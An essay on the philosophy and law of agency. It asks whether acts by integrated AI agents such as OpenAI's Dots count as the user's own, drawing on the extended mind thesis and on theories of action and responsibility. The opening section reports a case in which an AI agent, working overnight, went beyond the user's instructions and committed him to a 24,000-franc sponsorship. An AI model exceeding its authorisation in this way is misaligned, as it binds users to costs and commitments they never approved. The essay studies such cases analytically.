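# Whose Action Is It When a Tightly Integrated AI Agent Acts for a User?

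## The question and the four things it can mean

Whose action it is when an AI agent acts for someone is a question in the philosophy of action, in ethics and in law. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and accounts. It can search the web, write to people, fill in forms and make payments, and the user, the person it acts for, may learn of these actions only afterwards. A user whose AI agent has bought a train ticket will probably say "I bought a ticket", and nobody will object. If the ticket is for the wrong day, the user may well say that the software bought it. It is not obvious which description is right, or whether the answer has to be the same for every purpose.

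*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on legal responsibility for harm that AI agents cause, describes a case of this kind that Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, a yearly gathering of politicians and business leaders in Switzerland. During the night the agent got in touch with people who had links to the event, and it negotiated with a Swiss businessman while Heyneman was asleep. By the time he woke up, it had gone beyond his instructions and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

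Verbs like "negotiated" and "agreed" are hard to avoid in telling this story, but they already suggest an answer, since agreeing is something people do. It would be more cautious to say that the software sent messages that would have amounted to an agreement if a person had sent them. What Heyneman had authorised is also less clear than it looks. Yao reads him as authorising the software to arrange access to Davos, but not to commit him to a large payment. But Yao grants that the wording of such a request can be read both ways, because a user may approve broad outreach while having only meetings or a speaking slot in mind. Sponsorship is one of the ordinary ways to get onto a conference stage.

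### What makes an AI agent integrated

Heyneman made a request, but some newer products can act without one. An integrated AI agent is one with lasting memory of a single user, access to that user's accounts, and standing instructions to act without a new request. The best documented example in late 2026 is Dots, which OpenAI launched on 29 September. Meta says its competing product, Muse, can shop, book travel and work with connected services (International Business Times, *Tech Companies Are Betting Big On AI Agents*, 2026).

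Dots were at first expensive and available to few people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained to Sabrina Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that they need a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people use them. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide, which Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes as part of the company's contest with Meta. The uses on offer are mostly routine. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements and debugging computer systems.

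ChatGPT, the service through which people use Dots, used to save memories only during a conversation and only when given a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. Users had a fair idea of what it had saved because they had more or less told it what to remember. OpenAI says that in April 2025 it added a method it calls "dreaming", in which ChatGPT curates memories in the background from the chat history. As a result, ChatGPT can draw on a picture of the user that the user did not put together.

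The accounts a Dot uses also affect who appears to be acting. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported at the launch that each Dot works on a separate computer in the cloud, with a browser of its own, and that users can link it to over 4,000 apps. Since December, a Dot can also sign in to websites through a password manager, Ortiz writes. The website receives the same credentials the user would have typed, so it may be unable to tell the Dot from the user. OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). People who receive those emails would see a sender other than the user. Because the same software may appear as the user in one place and as an assistant in another, a third party (anyone the AI agent deals with or affects on the user's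 behalf) will form different beliefs about who is acting.

Standing instructions weaken the link between a request and an act the most. A user can tell a Dot to keep an eye on an internet bill, and weeks later it may flag a price rise and look for a better deal. In another example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought some weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user never mentioned the television and only approved the request.

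A Dot also needs this kind of approval for purchases, which it can make for Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States through a feature called Wallet. Dots are supposed to ask before other sensitive actions too, but how much this protects users depends on what counts as sensitive. In the Davos case, the trouble started with a promise, before any money moved, so a check only at payment would have come too late.

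When software acts unprompted, something must determine whether there is anything to do, a problem that software working on command does not have. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this the activation problem. Suppose a personal AI agent receives a critical warning from the user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a health alert because the user has not moved for hours, all within a few minutes. The signals alone do not determine which matters most, or whether to interrupt, wait or stay silent. Whatever the agent then does reflects a judgement about the user's priorities that the user has not made on that occasion.

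Ferreira, who works at Wyrde AI, sorts AI agents by whether they act under someone's mandate, a revocable authorisation that sets out what the software may do on that person's behalf. Agents without a mandate are autonomous, and those with one are delegated, like a coding program that completes a task for a developer. Ferreira reserves "symbiotic" for delegated agents whose mandate outlasts any single task and which stay coupled to the user's situation. This is close to an integrated AI agent, but a symbiotic system must also estimate the user's condition with calibrated uncertainty and personalise its help only within authorised bounds. A product could hold someone's memories, passwords and standing orders and still lack these virtues. The paper is purely theoretical and does not establish that any product on sale meets the standard.

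One of its distinctions is still useful. The customer can hold the power to revoke a mandate while the provider, the company that builds or runs the AI agent, holds the power to switch the software off. Ferreira adds that a mandate, while in force, makes the person who gave it answerable for the software's behaviour. This is a neat definition, but it needs an argument if it is also meant to settle who ought to answer for a sponsorship deal struck at night.

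OpenAI describes the relation between user and software in two ways that are hard to reconcile. The headings in its *Introducing dots* include "Dots are an extension of you" and "You're always in control". The Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), expresses the first idea with the word *bunshin*, a double or other self, and promises work that seems to come from the user's own hand before the user has thought of asking for it. This is advertising, and good evidence only of how OpenAI would like people to see the product. But the idea of an extension has a serious counterpart in philosophy, the extended mind thesis, which holds that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind. The talk of control suggests instead that the software is separate from the user, since people don't set access permissions for their own hands, only for something separate that might do what they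 don't want.

### Three uses of the word "agent"

In computing, an agent is a program of the sort just described. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under that person's control. In philosophy, an agent is whoever performs an action, so philosophers can sensibly ask whether an AI agent is an agent. Below, "AI agent" means the software, "legal agent" means an agent in the legal sense, and "the one who acts" means an agent in the philosophical sense.

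Whether software can be an agent in the philosophical sense depends on how demanding the definition is. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, set no single threshold and treat agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees: representing the surroundings, having goals, assigning expected values to the available options, choosing among them, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from results, and doing all this more or less without outside control. By that measure, a sponge larva swimming towards the light and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room both have a little agency, and an AI agent that negotiates by email plainly has more.

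But so little is needed for agency of this graded kind that having it doesn't settle whose act a particular deal was. Chai and Railton themselves observe that humans still mostly set the goals of current AI systems, whose freedom lies in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans. In the Davos case, too, Heyneman's goal was to get to Davos, and the software came up with the sponsorship as a step towards it. People can accept both points and still disagree about who made the deal.

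### Doing, blame, legal attribution and liability

Part of that disagreement comes from the question itself. Someone who asks "who did this?" may want to know who acted, who is to blame, whom the law treats as having acted, or who has to pay. The answers can differ even in ordinary cases that involve no software.

Authorship is the relation a person has to an action that is their own doing. A person's body can cause an event without the person being its author. If a house guest walks in her sleep and knocks her host's vase off a shelf, her arm causes the fall, but most people would say that she did not do anything in the sense in which she does things when awake.

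Being morally responsible for something means being a fit target of blame or praise for it, or being required to answer for it. The guest is not to blame for the blow. But if she has sleepwalked for years and had noticed the vase, her host can fairly complain that she said nothing the evening before, while she was awake. A person can be to blame for an outcome because of something they did or failed to do earlier.

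Legal attribution is a rule that treats an act as a given person's for a legal purpose, whoever performed it. The law often counts companies as persons, but a company can speak only through people. Suppose a company's spokesperson misreads her notes and announces that it will refund everyone who bought a faulty kettle, when the board had decided to offer repairs. The mistake and any blame for it are hers, but customers may still be able to hold the company to the refund.

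Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair a harm. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a parked car during his round, his employer must pay, even if the employer was in an office at the time and had chosen a driver with a clean record. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*. Yao explains that it covers wrongs employees commit within the scope of their employment, but not when they leave the job altogether for their own purposes. If the same driver takes the van to visit a friend in another city and hits a parked car there, the employer usually owes nothing under this rule. The driver is just as careless on both trips, but the purpose of the trip changes who must pay. An insurer may cover the cost in either case without having driven the van or done anything wrong. Yao likewise argues that insurance for AI agents deals with who pays but leaves open who is responsible and why.

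The everyday word "responsible" can carry any of these meanings, which makes some weak arguments look sound. A user can have a duty to pay without having performed the act, as the driver's employer does. A user can also deserve some blame even if the act was not their own, like the sleepwalker who kept quiet. The questions are still related. The employer has to pay because the driver was at fault, and people usually blame someone because they think that person did something. An answer to one question can therefore support an answer to another without settling it.

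In the Davos case, authorship is perhaps the hardest to pin down. Heyneman wanted to be at the event and started the software, so one might say that he made the deal, clumsily, through a program, or that the software made it. Or perhaps nobody did, and the messages that night were more like the falling vase, an event with causes and no author. Heyneman was asleep, as the guest was, but unlike the guest he had asked for something while awake, and no movement of his body that night sent the messages.

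Blame may fall on the user, who left an AI agent to deal with strangers overnight, and on the provider, whose product could commit a person to a five-figure sum without asking him first. The businessman's share depends on whether he realised he was negotiating with software, and whether anything in the exchange should have made him check with Heyneman.

Rules about authority, the power of one party to bind another, determine whether the acceptance would legally count as Heyneman's and so give him a contract for 24,000 francs. He might be bound by a deal that he did not make in any sense a philosopher would recognise, or he might share the blame without being bound.

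The remaining question is who bears any financial loss. If the organisers had turned away another sponsor because of the night's messages, the loss could fall on Heyneman, the provider, an insurer or the organisers themselves. Heyneman paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend, under threat of exclusion. That is poor evidence of whether he owed the 24,000 francs, since a person might pay that much for a seat either way.

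## When an outside tool counts as part of a person's mind

The best-known argument for the extended mind thesis comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In *The extended mind* (1998), they argued that whether an outside tool counts as part of a person's mind depends on how the person uses it.

### Otto's notebook

The argument starts with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps and can turn a shape by pressing a button. Clark and Chalmers cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio showing that turning a shape 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds on the screen, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 in the imagination. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape fits. If a brain implant turned the shape equally fast, most people would call that part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see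 no good reason to treat the button differently, since it does the same job and only its location differs.

They generalise this into what philosophers now call the parity principle. Under this principle, a part of the world is part of a person's thinking if it works as a process that people would readily count as thinking had it gone on inside the head.

Someone could accept this about processes and still insist that beliefs are in the brain. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates these two steps of the argument and criticizes the second, the claim about beliefs.

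In a thought experiment, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere, and he looks up the museum's address in it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

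Clark and Chalmers think that saying Otto only believed the address was in his notebook adds a pointless step, because nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto, whose body is physically identical to Otto's but whose notebook lists the museum on 51st Street, so he walks there. If each man's notebook holds some of his beliefs, two people with identical brains can have different beliefs.

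The example depends on how Otto uses the notebook, and Clark and Chalmers list four conditions that he meets:

- **Constant use.** Where the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- **Easy access.** He can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic trust.** He accepts what he reads without checking it.
- **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

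Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether past endorsement should be required, since people may acquire beliefs subliminally. The other conditions allow for some lapses. Otto keeps the beliefs stored in his notebook when he showers without it, just as Inga keeps hers when she falls asleep.

Two philosophers have since added conditions. Kim Sterelny requires personalisation, meaning that the tool must fit one person's use and that person's habits of thought must have changed to accommodate it. Robert Clowes requires that the person be able to inspect and revise what the tool contributes. Otto's notebook meets both conditions. He organised it for himself, built his routines around it, and can cross out an address that turns out to be wrong.

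### Objections to the thesis

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They argue that a close causal connection doesn't make one thing part of another. A river turns a mill wheel without being part of the mill. Even if Otto and his notebook interact closely, concluding that the notebook is part of his mind requires a further premise about what makes a process mental. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they had already conceded that thinking outside the skull is possible, but denied that anyone had shown it to exist.

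Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that these objections do not undermine the argument. Stating the thesis carefully does resolve part of the dispute. No single brain cell thinks that 2 + 2 = 4, yet brain cells are parts of a mathematician's mind, so a pencil need not think to be part of a mind. But this does not supply the premise Adams and Aizawa asked for. The parity principle relies on people recognising a mental process when they come across one, which is easy with remembering an address and much harder with software that sends emails overnight.

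A related objection is that the ink marks "53rd Street" mean something only because people use them that way, whereas thoughts have meaning without any such convention. *Extended mathematical cognition* answers this with Richard Menary's theory of cognitive integration, which holds that learned practices such as written calculation can be part of thinking.

Other critics worry that if the notebook counts as part of the mind, so will everything a person can look up, a problem philosophers call cognitive bloat. Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail their conditions unless someone was unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting. By the standards of 1998, many people now are both. *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, by Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, supposes that DBpedia, a machine-readable version of Wikipedia, meets the conditions for at least one of its users, in which case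 part of that person's mind would be a text that strangers can edit.

Requiring that a person has endorsed the information in the past is the obvious defence against bloat, since nobody has read and accepted the whole of Wikipedia. But Clark and Chalmers were least committed to this condition. If they drop it, bloat is hard to avoid. If they keep it for notebooks but not for brains, they treat internal and external memory differently, which the parity principle was meant to prevent. Some unequal treatment seems acceptable, because a notebook or a database can fill up with material that its owner has never seen, which is a reason to apply a stricter test to it.

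Robert Rupert rejects the thesis more directly. His view, known as embedded cognition, is that tools support thinking that remains inside the body. On this view, Otto depends on his notebook and trusts it, but the notebook is not part of his mind. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, the disagreement is over whether some of what people used to call the environment is literally part of a mind.

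Otto's behavior cannot settle whether his notebook is part of his mind, because both views predict that he will walk to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that their explanation of the walk is simpler because it leaves out beliefs about the notebook. Rupert's side can answer that an explanation may skip over the notebook for convenience without making it part of Otto. The embedded view is more cautious, since it accepts that Otto depends on the notebook without counting it as part of his mind. The choice between the views could still matter morally. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On their view, stealing Otto's notebook is closer to injuring him than to ordinary theft.

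Notebooks and brains also work differently. A later group of philosophers, including Menary and John Sutton, argued that this difference supports extension. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains their view that a tool can extend thinking by complementing what the brain does, without matching it. Pen and paper help with long multiplication because they keep figures in place while the brain works on something else. *Enacting Media* finds the same idea in Clark's other writings, so he may never have needed a close match. Complementarity suits AI better than parity does, since a language model is not much like human memory. But it also makes more tools eligible, so the conditions on how people use them have to exclude more.

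### AI extenders and collaborators

José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold applied the thesis to AI in *AI Extenders* (2019), before chatbots were common. They define a cognitive extender as an outside element, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person to enable or improve thinking, and whose benefit is lost entirely when the element is removed. Removing it can also leave the person less able than before they started using it, as when a driver has used satellite navigation for so long that she can no longer read a map. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that runs on AI.

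Losing a benefit when a tool is removed cannot be the whole test of whether the tool is part of a person's mind, since clients also lose a good accountant's help when she resigns. Hernández-Orallo and Vold therefore distinguish two arrangements. They write A[E] for a person, A, who is extended by a tool, E, and still thinks and acts as one individual, and A+E for two parties working together. They say the first is an extension rather than a collaboration because E lacks autonomy.

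A person who gives a whole novel to a translation program and collects the result, for example, has outsourced the job. She would be closer to A[E] if she worked through the text with the program, knowing where it tends to fail and correcting it along the way. If she knew a little of both languages, she might then produce a better translation than she or the program could alone.

The distinction is less clear for some of Hernández-Orallo and Vold's other examples. They include planning among the abilities AI could extend, and they mention systems that answer a person's emails. A program that suggests a timetable while its user arranges the day fits A[E] well enough. If the same program rearranges the day while the user is asleep, it is hard to call it non-autonomous. It may be better to apply the notation to particular uses than to products.

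Clark and Chalmers were less strict about autonomy. They allowed that a person's beliefs might be embodied in a spouse, a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. Even the waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a customer's beliefs about their favourite meals. In these examples, though, the other person mostly stores information. A secretary's knowledge of where her employer has to be on Tuesday might count as one of the employer's beliefs, but it doesn't follow that her decision to cancel the meeting is the employer's decision.

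In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) describe a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on and follows it without question as long as things go well. Without it, she could barely find her way. They treat her as an extended person, but they distinguish whether a tool is part of someone's thinking from whether it is part of the one who acts.

Philosophers used to treat how smoothly someone used a tool, without noticing it, as a sign of how much it belonged to them. AI also weakens this sign. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) discuss a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's strokes. The player may feel in perfect control while the racket anticipates her movements and changes them. They argue that the older conditions assumed a passive tool, so that the person was the only source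 of purposeful intervention. Generative AI adds a second source, and smooth use may only show that the person hasn't noticed it.

### What Clark and his co-authors wrote about generative AI

Clark returned to the subject in *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025). The paper describes Digital Andy, an OpenAI language model that answers questions about Clark's philosophy using a database of 58 of his publications. When someone asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to the model along with the question.

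The team asked the model 20 questions with and without the database. Without it, and with only a standard instruction to be helpful, the model answered "Who is Otto?" by mentioning the name's Germanic origins. With the database, it identified the man with the notebook. But when the team left out the database and told the model to impersonate Clark, some answers were nearly as good, so the model must already have learned some of his work in training. Smart and his co-authors didn't think this ruled out extension. If Inga used a notebook as Otto does, it would hardly matter that she could also have remembered the address.

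They were more troubled by what they call the agency problem. Otto opens his own notebook, but in Digital Andy the app looks things up and the model only receives the results. The paper concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though newer models that start their own searches would avoid the problem. Clark may not share this view, because a footnote attributes it to the lead author, Paul Smart, and says the authors disagree about the agency problem. The paper lists Clark's contribution as reviewing, editing and feedback.

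Engineers have also begun to apply the extended mind thesis to software, where the mind in question, if it is one, belongs to the program. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) draws on the parity principle to argue that a memory store can become part of an AI agent's own working memory, but only if the agent consults it while working and can read and write to it quickly compared with a step of reasoning. A store inside the program responds in about 100 microseconds and can qualify. One reached over a network takes about 110 milliseconds, and the paper counts it as an outside tool. More generally, *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a shift of memory and skills out of the model and into lasting structures that people can inspect.

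The same record of a user's life might therefore count as part of both the user's mind and the AI agent's memory. The thesis allows such sharing, as the DBpedia example shows, but the agency problem then arises for the user as well. If the user asks for her sister's address, she is doing much what Otto does. If the AI agent reads the address at night to send flowers, she has not looked anything up. Smart and colleagues discuss an imaginary helper, George, who fetches information for Otto. They allow that Otto's mind might still extend through George if George was answering a request or anticipating what Otto needed to know. That could cover a reminder of the sister's birthday, but it less plausibly covers flowers that the user hears about only after they are sent.

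### Testing the memory and the planning of an AI agent

Some parts of an integrated AI agent may count as part of the user's mind while others don't. The table shows how the conditions apply separately to the agent's memory of the user and to its planning, which turns goals into steps.

| Condition | Memory of the user | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Met if the user habitually consults it | Doubtful: much of it happens while the user is doing something else |
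| Easy access | Usually met | Partly met: the user can ask for a plan but may not see it develop |
| Automatic trust | Often met for simple personal facts | Not met where the user reviews the steps |
| Past endorsement | Met for what the user chose to save, not for what the software inferred | Not met: the steps are new |
| Personalisation | Met if the user's habits have adapted too | Weakly met: most of the fit comes from the memory |
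| Inspection and revision | Partly met | Mostly not met: the user can stop a plan but not correct the way the software plans |
| No autonomy | Met by the store itself | Not met |

The constant-use condition requires the user herself to rely on the memory when she acts, even if the software consults it all day. Planning could meet the condition for someone who always asks for a plan before deciding anything about her day, but standing instructions exist so that she doesn't have to ask.

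Access to the agent's memory is less certain than access to a notebook, because a search can miss a stored fact. Digital Andy missed the fact that Clark had a cat when it searched his work by section, but found it when it searched by paragraph. Clark and Chalmers would tolerate a slow connection, but they were reluctant to ascribe a belief to someone who has to struggle to retrieve it and gets mixed results. A memory that returns the user's allergy on Monday but not on Thursday would therefore be a poor candidate for part of the user's mind. The service may also go down, and New Scientist reports Clark's concern that people who extend themselves into generative AI become vulnerable to this. A short outage is no worse than Inga's loss of access to her memories while she sleeps, but permanently losing the account is more like Otto losing his notebook.

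If a tool must be trusted automatically to count as part of a person's mind, a careless user might meet that condition while a careful one fails it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not automatically accept what a language model tells them, so a person who uses one well consults it and is not extended by it. The paper prefers the idea of an AI extender, which doesn't require automatic acceptance. It also calls automatic acceptance the main way that human-AI teams go wrong. The problem is least worrying for plain facts about the user, such as her shoe size, which she can recognise as right. With planning, a request for approval deliberately interrupts automatic trust. A user who approves everything unread would restore that trust, but this seems a bad reason to call the plan part of her mind.

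The condition of past endorsement separates the two parts most clearly. An instruction to remember a trip to Singapore is much like an entry in Otto's notebook, but the user may not know about the memories that ChatGPT puts together in the background. If the software has inferred that a user dislikes seafood, and the thought has never occurred to her, it would be odd to say that she believes it. That is a good reason to keep the condition despite Clark and Chalmers's doubts. Planning meets the condition even less well, because a user who endorses a goal has not yet endorsed steps that the software still has to work out, such as the sponsorship at Davos.

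A store of facts about one user is about as personalised as a tool can be, provided that she has also adapted her habits to it, perhaps by no longer trying to remember birthdays. The model that does the planning may serve millions of others, and its plans suit her mostly because of the memory and instructions it works from. Providers can also undo this fit. Clowes and colleagues describe someone who has spent weeks getting used to an app and then performs worse when an update changes how its functions work.

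A user can read and correct the agent's memory if it is stored as text and the provider lets her see it. But *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) finds that users and developers still lack tools for tracing which items the software retrieved and how they affected the result. She can correct her sister's address and still be unable to tell which messages the old one affected. When the agent plans, she can refuse a step or stop the work, but this is the kind of control people have over a human assistant.

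As for autonomy, a store does nothing on its own, although the program that curates it is less passive. Planning means choosing steps that the user has not chosen, so unattended planning belongs with A+E. Clowes and colleagues do apply the term "AI extender" to software that anticipates its user's wishes. They imagine such software repeatedly showing takeaway offers, based on past behaviour, to someone who has just started a diet, and then a pizza arrives that he did not expect. The offers are at least comparable to unwelcome memories, which also come unasked, but the delivery is different because remembering a pizza does not make one arrive.

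## Whether an extended mind makes the AI agent's act the user's own

Suppose the record of a user's preferences in her AI agent really is part of her mind. When the software acts on that record and buys a train ticket, part of her mind has led to the purchase, so it is tempting to conclude that she bought the ticket. The argument has three premises:

1. The preferences and plans stored in the AI agent are part of the user's mind.
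2. Behaviour is a person's action if that person's own mental states cause it in the right way.
3. The stored preferences and plans cause the AI agent's behaviour in the right way.

So the AI agent's behaviour is the user's action.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. "Plans" has to mean plans the user made, such as an itinerary she saved or a standing instruction she gave, because the steps the software generates are poor candidates for parts of her mind. But this restriction leaves something other than the user between her stored preferences and the outcome.

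### The causal theory of action

Premise 2 comes from the causal theory of action, developed in its modern form by the philosopher Donald Davidson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates it with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Larry may also want a cream soda and know that Gus sells it. Either desire would give him a reason to go, but only the one that caused the trip explains why he went. Later versions of the theory add an intention to the desire and belief, since a person can for years want clean teeth and believe that a dentist would clean them without intending to go.

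Davidson holds that one action can have many descriptions. When a man flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar he didn't know about, he performs a single action, though he doesn't alert the burglar intentionally. Similarly, a user who types a request might buy a ticket by typing it. The purchase would then be the user's own action, with no need for an extended mind. But someone who persuades a friend to flip the switch has not flipped it herself, so this argument works only if the software is more like the wiring than like the friend.

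Davidson also thought that people never do more than move their bodies, and that "the rest is up to nature". The agent sends messages while the user sleeps, without any movement of her body, so premise 2 needs a wider notion of behaviour than his. Widening it seems reasonable. Researchers have worked on wheelchairs that a person steers with brain signals, without using a muscle. When such a chair works properly, it would be odd to deny that the person is driving it.

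### Whose preferences the software stores

The philosopher Keith Harris accepts that minds can extend but denies that the extended mind belongs to the person. When Otto relies on his notebook, the belief about the museum could belong to Otto or to a larger whole made up of Otto and the notebook, which Harris calls Otto+. Harris thinks that Otto+ believes the museum is on 53rd Street before anyone opens the notebook, and that Otto doesn't.

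Harris supports this by comparing a person who uses a notebook to the navigation team of a navy ship. Edwin Hutchins studied how such a team works out the ship's position using charts and instruments. People who write about this work credit the whole team with the thinking, and nobody supposes that one sailor has grown to include the others. Harris sees no reason to treat the person with the notebook differently. He also points out that if the notebook were part of Otto's own memory, Otto would have no serious memory problem once he started using it. But the notebook only helps Otto live with Alzheimer's disease and doesn't cure it.

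Harris also uses an example from Aizawa in which Otis, a student, copies his chemistry textbook onto cards and reads them during the exam. Otis plainly doesn't know much chemistry, even if he would accept everything on the cards. Harris concludes that the knowledge belongs to Otis+. This example is less useful for questions about action, because a person can fail to earn knowledge, but a belief can guide what she does however she came by it. For example, a tourist who walks to 53rd Street because a stranger sent her there is still acting on her own belief.

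The obvious reply is that Otto is Otto+. Clark and Chalmers describe Otto as a coupling of a body with outside resources. Miljana Milojević has defended the reply by appealing to psychological continuity, the idea that a person survives as whoever has the right mental connections to her earlier self. Harris answers that biological Otto is also continuous with the earlier Otto. The earlier Otto would then have two successors, and Milojević's version of the theory rules out identity when there is more than one. But Harris's answer assumes that two thinkers are present after Otto starts using the notebook, which Clark and Chalmers would deny.

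If Harris is right, a whole that includes both the user and her AI agent bought the ticket, so we can't conclude that she did. It doesn't follow that the software bought it either, just as the charts didn't bring the ship into harbour by themselves.

Telakivi and colleagues distinguish between being part of someone's thinking and being part of the one who acts. This distinction raises a similar doubt without adding another thinker. Even if the stored preferences are part of how a user thinks, she may not control the behaviour that results.

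### Whether a cause in the user's mind is enough

Harry Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who takes a drug because he craves it, but who wishes the craving did not move him. The craving is his and it causes what he does, but Frankfurt thought an action is fully a person's own only if it comes from a desire the person wants to be moved by.

An AI agent that learns from past behaviour can easily act on the wrong desire. The dieter who receives an unexpected pizza did want takeaway food on many evenings, so the software's record of him may be accurate. But when he started his diet, he decided that this desire should no longer determine his dinner. A standing instruction does better on Frankfurt's test, because a user who gives one is deciding which of his wishes should count.

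Michael Bratman's work on planning supports this. For Bratman, a policy such as exercising once a week is a general intention that covers many future actions and saves the person from having to decide again each time. A standing instruction to watch the internet bill is much the same, except that it is stored outside the head. But someone with a policy of exercising on Sundays still has to notice that it is Sunday and go for the run herself, whereas the software both detects the price rise and searches for a better deal.

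John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person has "guidance control" of her behaviour if it comes from a process that is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Roughly, the process must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern and lead to different behaviour in at least some cases where there is good reason for it. An AI agent that buys train tickets may well respond to reasons, since it would probably have looked for another train if the ticket had cost three times as much. It is harder to show that the process is the user's own. For Fischer and Ravizza, people make a process their own by taking responsibility for it, which includes seeing themselves as the source of what it brings about. Many users will willingly take that responsibility for purchases they like.

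These accounts don't refute premise 2 if an action is simply something a person does. The reluctant addict takes the drug himself. Frankfurt's test and guidance control are mainly about freedom and responsibility, so they show how an action can be a person's own to a greater or lesser degree.

Frankfurt had another complaint about the causal theory, and this one does affect whether a person acts at all. He thought the theory concentrates too much on what happens before a movement, when it matters more whether the person guides the movement as it happens. Guiding need not take effort. A driver coasting downhill may do nothing for a while because he is content with the car's speed and direction, but the car is still under his guidance if he is ready and able to intervene. A user who watches her AI agent fill in a form is in a similar position, unlike one who is asleep.

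Tomczyk, a philosopher who accepts that thinking can extend into artefacts, argues that only the conscious human part of an extended system acts. On this view, acting requires experiencing oneself as the source of what one does and understanding what one intends, and a notebook can do neither. Tomczyk relies on Chalmers's argument that consciousness cannot extend, even if belief can, because conscious information must be directly available for controlling behaviour as a whole. The address in Otto's notebook isn't directly available, because it has to pass through his eyes and the visual part of his brain before it reaches the parts that control behaviour. It can therefore be a belief that Otto isn't currently thinking about, but not part of his consciousness.

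Tomczyk also describes a case in which Otto commits a crime and can remember it only by reading his notebook. If the notebook is part of Otto, then the criminal seems to be Otto-plus-notebook, and it would be unjust to punish Otto without it. Tomczyk finds this hard to accept and thinks the person to punish is Otto, who alone was aware of committing the crime. Much the same puzzle arises when a man forgets his crime after a head injury, and nobody concludes from that case that brains aren't part of people. The story proves little by itself, and Tomczyk treats it only as a reason to look for arguments against extended agency.

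The appeal to consciousness is stronger, although it can't require people to pay attention to everything they do. Someone who locks her front door while thinking about work has still locked it. But she would probably notice if the key got stuck, whereas a sleeping user wouldn't notice if her AI agent bought the wrong ticket.

### Counting the device as part of the one who acts

Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza defend the view that Tomczyk rejects. They argue that people worry about technology taking over their choices because they assume that a person ends at the skin. In their view, once someone has knowingly taken up a device and it has become part of how she thinks, she and the device together are a single actor, and the device threatens her self-control no more than her own memory does.

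They also make a moral argument. Someone who suddenly loses a device she has long relied on loses some of her ability to act, and it would be unjust to hold her fully responsible for failing at things she always did with its help. This seems right for someone like Neil Harbisson, an artist who sees no colours and has an implant that turns them into sound, which he regards as part of his body.

Tomczyk agrees that people who lose such devices deserve special treatment, but doesn't think this makes the device part of the person who acts. That seems correct. The moral argument is a good reason to protect Harbisson's implant, but a poor reason to treat whatever a device might do as his own action. His implant lets him hear that a wall is red, and he decides whether to paint it. If the implant also ordered the paint while he slept, we would need another argument to show that he had ordered it.

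Treating software as part of the user would also make its mistakes the user's own. Clowes and colleagues imagine Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate between candidates. If the system is only a tool, attention turns to its developer. If it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions seem to be hers. Clowes and colleagues compare Janet with Anna, an architect who works out her designs with software and whom most people would credit with the results. Anyone who credits Anna has some reason to say that Janet made the biased decisions.

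People do not always judge integrated devices consistently. Telakivi and colleagues describe Reko, who uses an AI assistant to organise his work, his children's hobbies and his contact with old friends. After a while he finds that his daily choices come from the assistant. It seems natural to treat this assistant as an intrusion, but to see a device that helps someone control his temper as part of him. Telakivi and colleagues think there can be a principled reason for the difference. The helpful device supplies an ability that a person needs to act morally, while Reko's assistant suppresses one.

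This can justify treating two devices differently. It doesn't justify a user saying "I bought a ticket" when the date is right and "the software bought it" when the date is wrong, because the same software may have bought both tickets in the same way.

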